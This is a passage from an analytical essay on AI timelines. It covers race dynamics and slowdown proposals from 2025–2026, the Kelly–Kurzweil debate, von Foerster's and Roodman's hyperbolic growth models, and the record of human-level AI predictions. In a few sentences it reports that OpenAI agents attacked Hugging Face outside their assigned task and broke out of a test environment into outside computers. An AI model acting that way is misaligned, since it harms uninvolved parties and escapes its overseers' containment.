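The list is much better evidence that people could delay parity than that they could prevent it. That is probably enough for Grace, who is arguing for slowing AI down. She complains that people treat any force above zero as unlimited, and so assume that if stalling AI "can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". If parity would otherwise come in 2035, a restraint that failed after fifteen years might still move it to 2050.

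### Who gains from calling it inevitable

Another objection is that the people who call AI inevitable are often the people building it. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz commented that the essay "also reads as a positioning statement". If powerful AI is coming anyway, a company bears less blame for building it and can present itself as the careful alternative.

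A claim can be true even if somebody profits from it, but the second table shows how the claim that nobody can stop could help to make itself true. In that table, both sides hold back if each is fairly confident that the other will. Every announcement of that claim lowers their confidence, and once it falls below 44 percent, both sides build. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic, which is trying to lead the industry by good example and so has to stay near the front. He argues that this induces other companies to race too.

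Simple self-interest doesn't explain the executives' later behaviour. By the end of 2026 Amodei was asking for laws that would slow his own company, and OpenAI wanted shared standards so that progress could continue without "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Rules can protect established companies from newcomers, so self-interest may play a part too. But a company in the position shown in the first table would also ask for such rules, because a rule that binds everybody would get it 3 instead of 1.

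### What companies and governments did in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Four months later Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. This would be expected under the race argument, because the pledge bound only one competitor.

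In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assigned task. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Now he believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Employees of AI companies made a similar appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

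Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. The evaluators matter most for the race argument because they would raise the chance of catching a company that cheats. Agreements between companies may need exemptions from antitrust law, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

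OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Under the strict form of the race argument, no competitor would hold back like this. But the pause followed trouble with OpenAI's own agents, and a company that expects its product to misbehave may have commercial reasons to wait.

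Governments were divided. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). In November he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports, but added that "we have to watch it". His government nevertheless agreed with China to hold a regular dialogue on the subject (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the US Treasury secretary, he and President Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. The dialogue and the unwritten agreement could build trust, but neither prevents anyone from developing superintelligence.

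Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign an AI agreement in November 2027. He cited a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. According to Associated Press, the institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. That is very little for a body that might have to verify a slowdown.

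On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic will test a 14-day wait.

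Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how far such measures would move the dates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He uses the group's model of AI progress and gives medians with wide uncertainty. His figures for the waiting periods are for the date when AI can automate nearly all white-collar work, which is close to parity without the physical skills, while his figure for the postponed training is for dangerous capabilities.

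| Measure | Possible delay | Could it prevent parity? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days | No |
| Anthropic keeps to a 14-day wait | about 4 weeks | No |
| A law requires a 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | No |
| Companies and governments pace AI as Amodei proposes | a year or two, he hopes | No |
| Governments limit the supply of chips | years | Only if they keep tightening the limit |
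| Governments ban superintelligence until it is safe | uncertain | Only if the ban also stops parity and never ends |

The six-week postponement moves the date by only a few days because research goes on in the meantime. Even a complete halt to training might delay parity by less time than the halt lasted if companies kept collecting chips and used them all afterwards.

A ban on superintelligence would not clearly cover parity. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and these would not clearly cover it either. Taken literally, such a limit lets machines equal people and restricts only how far they surpass them. But abilities are uneven, so a system that still trails people in memory or manual skill may be far above them in everything else. A strict limit on its strengths could then stop its development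 before it reached parity in its weaknesses. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not directly show whether a robot can clear a table.

Lifland wants much more than Amodei does. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. Even this is a plan for delay, since he wants to hold back dangerous systems only until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. The delay would become permanent only if they never learned how and the agreement still held.

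## Why the Singularity can look near at any date

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the Singularity has no date, so a slowdown could not postpone it. He argued in a 2006 essay that it will always seem about to happen and never will, and he reposted the essay on The Technium in 2026 because people still believed they were living through a singularity. Kurzweil replied in May 2006, and much of their disagreement was about what people can learn from a growth curve.

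### Kelly's essay and Kurzweil's reply

Kelly also doubted that superintelligence would make anyone immortal, as Kurzweil hoped, and compared that hope to the Rapture, when some Christians expect to go to heaven without dying. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) did not address this objection, but he did answer Kelly's point that a chimpanzee can't build a mind smarter than its own, so perhaps people can't either. He wrote that chimpanzees fall just short because they lack the larger brain and well-placed thumb that technology requires, while people have both and could already simulate parts of their own brains. He expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, but the AI systems of 2026 came from machine learning instead.

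The sharpest disagreement was over a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", from Kurzweil's 2005 book. It plots major events in the history of life and technology by how long ago each one happened and how much time passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the time by ten. The events fall close to a straight line, with shorter gaps towards the present. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before his own time. The writer Kevin Drum extended it to the present, which seemed to put the Singularity at that moment. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a similar chart in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was happening then.

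Suppose that major events happened 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, they lie on a straight line. Extending the line gives another major event a year ago, one five weeks ago, one four days ago, and infinitely many more before now. The extra events crowd together just before the present because the chart measures time backwards from the present on a logarithmic axis, which has no zero.

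Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that one may extend a straight line only if time is on an ordinary axis and the growing quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that new technologies can sustain the growth. He was right about the axes. Kelly had also confused the two kinds of chart, since exponential growth gives a straight line when one axis is logarithmic, but not when both are. Franklin would not have got a straight line from the events in the example either. In 1800 he would have known only the first of them, which was some eight centuries old, and he would have had to add a few recent ones, such as his own lightning rod.

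But Kurzweil won this point by limiting what the chart could show. He wrote that the only purpose of such charts was to show that change had sped up in the past. If so, the chart supports no date for the Singularity, even though it is called a countdown.

Kelly had attacked the mathematical sense of "singularity", a point where the curve shoots up to infinity. Kurzweil replied that infinity was irrelevant and that the word referred instead to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but an outsider has difficulty seeing further in. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and that the Singularity "is not a discrete event".

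### The view from any point on the curve

Take a quantity that doubles every 2 years, and call its level in year *t* $Q(t)$. After a further *u* years it has grown by a factor of

$$\frac{Q(t+u)}{Q(t)}=2^{u/2}.$$

The starting year *t* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the growth ahead looks the same from every date. A thousandfold increase takes $2\log_2 1000$ years, or almost 20, whether one starts in 2006 or 2036. But a fixed level, such as a million times the level of 2006, gets closer as the years pass.

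| Viewed from | Level (2006 = 1) | A thousand times the level of that year | A million times the level of 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1 | 2026, 20 years off | 2046, 40 years off |
| 2016 | 32 | 2036, 20 years off | 2046, 30 years off |
| 2026 | about 1,000 | 2046, 20 years off | 2046, 20 years off |
| 2036 | about 33,000 | 2056, 20 years off | 2046, 10 years off |

On a chart with linear axes, scaled to fit the latest value, the level of ten years earlier is only 3 percent of the full height. The curve therefore looks flat for a long stretch and then almost vertical, whenever the chart is drawn. Kelly's essay includes plots by Philip Winston that show this. Winston extended the same curve ten years at a time, and each time the section that had looked vertical flattened out and a new steep section appeared at the right-hand edge.

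Kurzweil's event horizon doesn't by itself avoid this problem. If people can imagine a world with ten times the current computing power but not one with a thousand times as much, the limit of their foresight is always less than 20 years away. That limit moves a year later with each year that passes.

His better answer was that growth transforms the world once it reaches a high enough level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million to 80 million in the same time. It grew eightfold in both periods, but the second increase changed ordinary life because the network had become large relative to the world's population, which had hardly grown, and could reach a good part of it.

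Parity is a level of this kind. Kelly's argument works against defining the Singularity as the point where the curve gets steep, since there is no such point, but it doesn't rule out a date for parity with a fixed human level. Kelly also wrote that intelligence has been improving itself throughout evolution without any break. That may be true, but parity can have a date without a break, just as a child who grows smoothly passes a parent's height on a particular day.

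The date of parity can be hard to predict if nobody knows what the human level is. In the example, setting that level ten times too low makes the predicted date nearly 7 years too early, and setting it a thousand times too low makes it 20 years too early. Either mistake shifts the date only once, and parity then gets a year closer every year. For parity to stay 20 years away, people would have to keep raising their estimate of the human level by a factor of 32 every decade, or growth would have to slow.

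### Curves with a date built in

Hyperbolic growth is different because its formula reaches infinity in a definite year. In the most famous example, that year was 2026, when AI executives were arguing about the Singularity. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* in November 1960. The title gives the day on which the human population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

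Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down. Von Foerster thought that people might be an exception, because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at overcoming its environment and grows faster. He wrote this as

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=aN^{1+1/k},$$

where *N* is the number of people and *a* and *k* are constants to be found from the data. This is the feedback equation with $p=1+1/k$. Fitting it to 24 estimates of world population gave a *k* of 0.99, so *p* was about 2, and the solution was

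$$N=\frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}.$$

The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026. Each doubling takes about half the time left, so the doublings come faster and faster. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

As long as the formula holds, this date is the same for observers at any time, unlike the wall on an exponential chart. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

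The next table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population. The figures up to 1999 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and the last is a United Nations figure that Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026?* reports.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
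| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The population ran ahead of the formula until around 1993, when it began to fall behind, according to the historian Alan MacEachern. A bibliography on the website of Stuart Umpleby, who followed the debate, lists a 1987 article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* recounts that the demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the prediction would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable. It did fail, but only about three decades after he wrote. Other critics pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby, so the formula had to break down before the predicted end.

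It broke down much sooner than that. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The United Nations expects the population to reach about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly.

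Von Foerster would not have been surprised. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published in 1960, he did not really believe in the infinity. His paper was partly an argument for limiting births, and its prediction depended on an "if". The exact day was a joke too, Cohen says, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had an error of five and a half years either way. (Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where AI was on the agenda, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*.)

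Even that error range was probably too narrow. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post, notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the historical data reasonably well if *k* is 1.17. A very close fit can still give a useless date. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a simple hyperbola accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in world output between the years 1 and 1973, but that hyperbola reaches infinity in 1987. The paper argues for a steeper type of hyperbola for output, and it aims to explain past growth, not to forecast.

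A date calculated from hyperbolic growth can also recede. If *p* is exactly 2 and the current growth rate is *g*, the curve reaches infinity in 1/*g* years. At the 2.1 percent growth rate of 1968, that was 48 years ahead, in 2016. At half that rate in 2020, it was 95 years ahead, in 2115. If growth had stayed at 2 percent, someone who recalculated the date each year would always have found it 50 years off. So a person who mistakes exponential growth for hyperbolic growth will calculate that the Singularity is near, whatever the year.

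### Roodman's date of 2047

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) applies a similar equation to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman worked for the grant-making organization then called Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how strange the coming century might be.

Roodman used a toy economy to show why output might grow hyperbolically. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, from 4 to 36, compared with fourfold in the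 generation before.

His full model adds random shocks to represent events like the Black Death, and he ran it forward 10,000 times from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. The chance that output never became infinite was 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the same median year.

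The second of those probabilities deserves no weight as a forecast, because Roodman calculated it by assuming his equation is correct, and his own tests suggest it is not quite correct. Output in the nineteenth century was higher than in more than 90 percent of the paths he simulated from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model implies. He reads the infinity as a sign that the model becomes inaccurate beyond some point, partly because real inventions take time to spread. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, the explosion turns into a collapse.

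There is also a good explanation for why growth has not sped up since 1880. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the end of this loop to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries get richer, which meant that extra output no longer produced extra people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that ideas get harder to find, so an economy needs an exponentially growing population just to keep its growth rate constant.

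Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers, as earlier societies turned food into people. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible route to another explosion. But if output can explode only once machines do research, his date of 2047 is weak evidence about when machines will be able to do it, because his curve reflects many past occasions when something revived growth and contains no information about AI.

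### Standards that rise as machines meet them

Parity gets closer each year only if the standard for human-level intelligence stays fixed, and people have often changed it. In the mid-twentieth century, many researchers thought a machine would have to be intelligent to play chess well. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, hardly anyone concluded that it was as intelligent as he was.

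Turing's test has followed the same pattern since language models began to pass it. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, calls it "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence" in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He also calls it a moving benchmark, because what it takes to convince people changes. The same article, from August 2026, offered ARC-AGI as a more objective measure and gave the best machine score as 30.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice that in early September.

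If people choose a harder test after each success, parity can seem one step away for decades. Enthusiasts take this as proof that sceptics will never be satisfied. Sceptics fairly reply that the early tests were poor. People trusted chess as a sign of intelligence because someone who plays it well can usually do many other things that need thought. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that a machine can play well without those other abilities. Dropping a test for that reason is ordinary scientific progress, as when doctors stop relying on a symptom that turns out to have several causes.

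The reply works for some of the newer tests but not others. People can solve all the environments in ARC-AGI-3, so a machine that fails there lacks something that people have. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions across many subjects, and Live Science reports that experts consider acing it a prerequisite for AGI. Surely no single person could ace it. By that standard no person has general intelligence, so the exam must test for something well above parity. A useful check on any new standard is whether ordinary people, or at least ordinary specialists in their own field, would pass.

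Someone who wants the Singularity to have arrived can also lower the standard, either by choosing a definition that present machines already meet or by not defining it at all.

### Whether anybody would notice

Musk said in January 2026 that the Singularity had arrived, and said so again in November. In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that the world had reached it. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed such talk as "made up", according to The Week.

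Altman had made a similar claim in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which says that humanity is already past the event horizon. The essay also describes progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Seth uses nearly the same image to reach the opposite conclusion. He told Live Science that the way ahead looks impossibly steep from anywhere on an exponential, so it is "a very bad idea" to treat the steepness as evidence of a critical point. The algebra supports Seth, because if the curve looks the same in every year, its appearance in 2026 can't show that 2026 is special.

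As further evidence, Musk pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the break-ins showed OpenAI's incompetence in sealing off the test environment. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how capable the agents were. His more persuasive argument is that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, although he grants that AI which improves mainly by optimizing itself is "slowly arriving".

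In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus tests the executives' claims against several definitions of the Singularity, because he found none in their statements. Kurzweil's definition requires people to merge with computers, which has not happened. Technology has not escaped human control either, since we could still switch the machines off and are stopped mainly by greed. He thinks we can still see some way into the future. Good's definition requires machines far beyond any human, and Marcus calls the idea that they exist "laughable".

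He also notes that companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again. This is good evidence that HLMI has not arrived, because no company would rehire people if machines did every task better and more cheaply. It is weaker evidence under definitions that ignore cost. His claim about the off switch is the weakest. If greed reliably keeps people from using it, as the race argument suggests, being able to use it is little reassurance.

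All of this assumes that people would recognize the Singularity as it happened, but Kelly thinks they would not, because a change of this kind is visible only afterward. He imagines someone at a campfire 100,000 years ago announcing to the group that they are all talking, and none of the others understanding what he means. The investor Esther Dyson told Kelly that waking up is similar, since a dreamer doesn't know there is anything to wake from. In an interview that The Week quotes, Bostrom makes the same point by describing a person who falls into a black hole. The person crosses the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet everything seems the same as before.

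If they are right, that counts against the executives, who claim to have noticed. But Bostrom's comparison supports less than it seems to, because something that nobody can feel may still be measurable. Although the traveller feels nothing at the horizon, the horizon has a definite position, and a traveller who knew the black hole's mass and the distance to its centre could work out when the crossing would come.

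How well this works depends on which event is meant by the Singularity. Nobody could overlook a merger of humans and machines that required brain surgery on millions of people. Runaway improvement would be much harder to recognize early, when it can look like ordinary exponential growth. Parity is in between. It might arrive without changing daily life, but people who gave machines the same tests every six months could say afterwards, to within six months, when machines passed the last one.

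They would have to agree on the tests in advance, or the standard could rise or fall with the results. Marcus did this about eighteen months before the claims of July 2026, when he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a researcher who now runs an institute for evaluating AI, on ten tasks that a machine should do as well as the best human experts. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Few people could do even one, so the list sets a far higher bar than parity with an average adult, but Marcus can't be accused of raising it after seeing the results. In July, he thought that current AI could do at most two of the ten. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later, and it isn't obvious whether it counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize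 in mathematics.

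## The record of dated predictions

Marcus and Brundage wrote down in advance what would settle their bet. Most people who have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s did not, so it can be hard to say whether they were wrong. Muehlhauser (2016) read the original texts of many early predictions and found that later writers commonly exaggerate the best-known ones.

| Predictor | Year | Prediction | Latest date | Result by the end of 2026 |
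|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within 10 years | 1967 | 30 years late |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any human work within 20 years | 1980 | Failed |
| Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978 | 1978 | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" this century | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | about 1997 | Failed |
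| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take 10 years | 2004 | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | 2029 | Open, or partly met |

### What the predictors wrote

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of full parity. Muehlhauser is less sure, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Simon was relying on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work at which machines outperform them least. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing one, since it frees her to operate.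 Simon could therefore consistently expect people to go on working even if machines could do every job. That would be parity in ability but not HLMI, which also requires machines to be cheaper at every task. He was wrong on either reading, since no machine in 1980 could clean a house or hold a conversation.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, was more careful in 1961, when he was 33. He said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and the word "may" meant that no outcome could prove him wrong. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is thirty years, the deadline for that prediction was 1997. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess that year, but machines still couldn't do most other kinds of intellectual work.

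Minsky may not have made the most embarrassing prediction attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald", so his article is weak evidence of what Minsky said. Minsky later claimed to have shared the view of John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record that Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this dates from 1981, after the early optimism had failed.

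Good gave at least four estimates in eleven years. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. He changed the date to 1978 in a 1962 paper, to "more probable than not" by 2000 in 1965, and to about 1994 in 1970. The 1965 estimate is the hardest to fault, because "more probable than not" can mean a chance only slightly above 50 percent, and missing the date is weak evidence against an estimate that low.

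Vinge allowed thirty years for superhuman intelligence, a period that ended in 2023, but he also wrote that he would "be surprised" if it came after 2030, which is about four years away. His prediction is also hard to judge because one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence is a person working very closely with a computer. He thought that in 1993 somebody with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test, so a generous reader could say that the event had already happened when he made the prediction.

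Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999, but his descriptions of what machines will do by then differ. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes him as predicting that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". GPT-4.5 arguably did this in 2025, if five minutes of chat is enough. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects a 2029 machine to "do everything that any human being can do". That includes plumbing and driving in any conditions, so this prediction is close to HLMI without the cost condition. He could easily be right about the Turing test and wrong about the broader prediction.

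### People who expected a longer wait

Some people who worked with computers disagreed with Simon and Minsky. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He thought it possible, but doubtful, that with more memory the machine could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, called these nice bets but asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

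The earliest known survey on the subject suggests that this caution was common by 1972. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Asked when a computer would show intelligence "at adult human level", 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said more than 50. *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when human-level AI might arrive, notes that the article says little about the poll's methods. Michie wrote that such forecasts had no objective basis and that he could only record opinions.

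*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022. Grace concludes that AI researchers did not simply say "twenty years" every year from the 1950s onwards. When she wrote, only about a quarter of the answers had proved wrong. More than half have now, because 2022 passed without a machine of adult human level. GPT-4, released the following year, scored 27 percent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. The respondents were much more cautious than Simon, but most were still too optimistic. Some who chose 50 years may have meant slightly longer, however, since the survey seems to have offered only a few options.

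Part of the gap between the survey and the famous predictions probably exists because people who think human-level AI is a century away have little reason to say so publicly. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that surveys tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

### What 95 predictions had in common

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a much larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something near it. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint when the predictor gave a range and the median answer when the source was a survey.

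Of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala counted, 34, or 36 percent, placed parity 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, which was the most common answer. The rest varied so widely that two people writing at the same time often gave dates fifty years apart, so most of them had to be badly wrong. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had placed parity about as far ahead as the others did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that the newer predictions suffered from the same biases.

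That inference is weaker than it looks, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures were bound to include few long-range predictions. The peak at around 20 years may also come partly from the method. If "within forty years" is treated as a range starting when the prediction was made, its midpoint is 20 years away, even if the speaker meant something closer to 40. AI Impacts notes that under this method "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates 50 years apart.

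Their argument for expecting poor forecasts holds up better. Experts tend to judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, so nobody has had practice at predicting it. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which people can schedule, from "insight", which is so hard to foresee that mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a major problem. If human-level AI needs new insights, predicting it is even harder, because a mathematician at least knows what has to be proved, while nobody knows what the missing insights about AI are.

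### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that 62 experts and 33 non-experts had given nearly indistinguishable predictions, so expertise seemed to add nothing. In 2016 AI Impacts noticed that the pair's public spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It had eight columns for how each person had reached the prediction, one of them headed "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were marked in that column and 33 were not, the same split as the reported experts and non-experts.

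The heading seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An expert who gave reasons therefore went into the non-expert group, while a journalist who reported experts' views went into the expert group. The expert group of 62 included Darrach of *Life* magazine but not Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematics of general intelligence. Good and Kurzweil were in both groups because the spreadsheet included several predictions by each. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made this mistake.

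Armstrong then compared the predictions by occupation. In the table, "AGI researchers" are those who work directly on general intelligence rather than on other kinds of AI.

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10–25 years | Predicted a wait of more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

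The groups' predictions differ widely. The table can't show which group was most accurate, because most of the predicted dates have not yet come. AGI researchers may expect a shorter wait because they know more about the problem, or because people who already expect a short wait are more likely to take up the work. AGI researchers' and futurists' predictions still cluster at 10 to 25 years. The cluster is much weaker among the other AI researchers, since nearly as many of them expected to wait more than 75 years.

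AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI. It added a few predictions and ended with 65. Their median wait was 30 years, by a slightly different measure from Armstrong's. All six predictions from before 1980 gave shorter waits than the median, which would happen by chance only one time in 64, so the pioneers probably were unusually optimistic. But even the cleaned data come from a narrow group of people. Muehlhauser traces about 70 percent of the predictions to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and the people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search among ordinary machine-learning researchers might have produced different results.

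### Whether people date the event within their own lifetime

Kevin Kelly offered another explanation for the dates in a 2007 essay, *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He argued that people tend to predict that technologies such as superintelligence will arrive just before the end of their own lives. He named the point after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. Some people attribute this tendency to wishful thinking, since a superintelligence that arrived in time might save the predictor from dying. Kelly's own explanation was that people find it hard to imagine the world after their death, so they place whatever they can imagine within their lifetimes. He admitted that he had not checked many predictions.

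Armstrong and Sotala estimated the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions and found that only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The correlation between age and waiting time is a stronger test. If people dated human-level AI to the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would typically predict a wait of about 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of about 10, so the correlation would be close to −1. In AI Impacts' cleaned data it is −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03 percent of the variation in waiting times. A sample this small could hide a slight tendency, but not the one Kelly described. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI.

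Kelly's pattern seemed right because anyone under 60 who expects a wait of 20 years will probably expect to live to see the event, whether or not they are hoping for rescue. Kurzweil fits the pattern, since he would be 81 in 2029, but any large set of predictions will contain a handful of cases like his.

### A test for "always twenty years away"

Vinge gave calendar years for his prediction because a person can say "thirty years from now" every year without being proved wrong. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, and Vinge wanted to avoid the same ambiguity.

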